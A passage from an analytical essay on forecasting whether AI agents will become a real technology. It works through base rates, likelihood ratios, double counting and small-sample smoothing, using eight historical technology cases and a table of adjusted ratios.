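The same signals can lead to a forecast of 56 or 25 percent depending on the base rate, so the choice of reference class still matters when the signals are good. The debate about whether AI is a normal technology is partly a debate about that base rate. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would take it from past technologies. Someone who thinks agents are different would start with a higher one, or would give less weight to an unfavourable signal that a new model might reverse within months.

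The last two rows correct for double counting. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each signal adds new information. Customers who keep using a product are usually the ones who buy more of it, so repeat use and paid expansion may largely measure the same satisfaction. If the forecaster keeps the ratio of 3 and drops the ratio of 2, the probability of arrival falls from 56 to 39 percent.

### What eight cases can support

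The ratios would have to come from cases like the eight in the comparison table, five real arrivals and three false starts. If a signal appeared in all five arrivals and one of the three false starts, its raw ratio would be 1 divided by 1/3, or 3. Raw ratios from so few cases are unsafe because a signal that appeared in some arrivals but no false starts would get an infinite ratio, which would make the forecaster certain of a real arrival.

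A standard remedy is to add one imaginary case with the signal and one without it to each group. The share with the signal becomes 6 out of 7 (0.86) among arrivals and 2 out of 5 (0.40) among false starts. The ratio drops to about 2.1 but is still very sensitive to single cases, as the table shows for a signal present in all five arrivals.

| False starts with the signal | Adjusted ratio | A 30 percent base rate becomes |
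|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 4.3 | 65 percent |
| 1 of 3 | 2.1 | 48 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 1.4 | 38 percent |
| 3 of 3 | 1.1 | 31 percent |

Changing one debatable mark, such as whether Lisp machine sales in 1985 counted as paid expansion, can therefore move the forecast by 7 to 17 percentage points. If we assume beforehand that every possible share is equally likely, the middle 90 percent of plausible values for the estimate of 2.1 runs from about 1.1, which is almost no evidence, to about 9.
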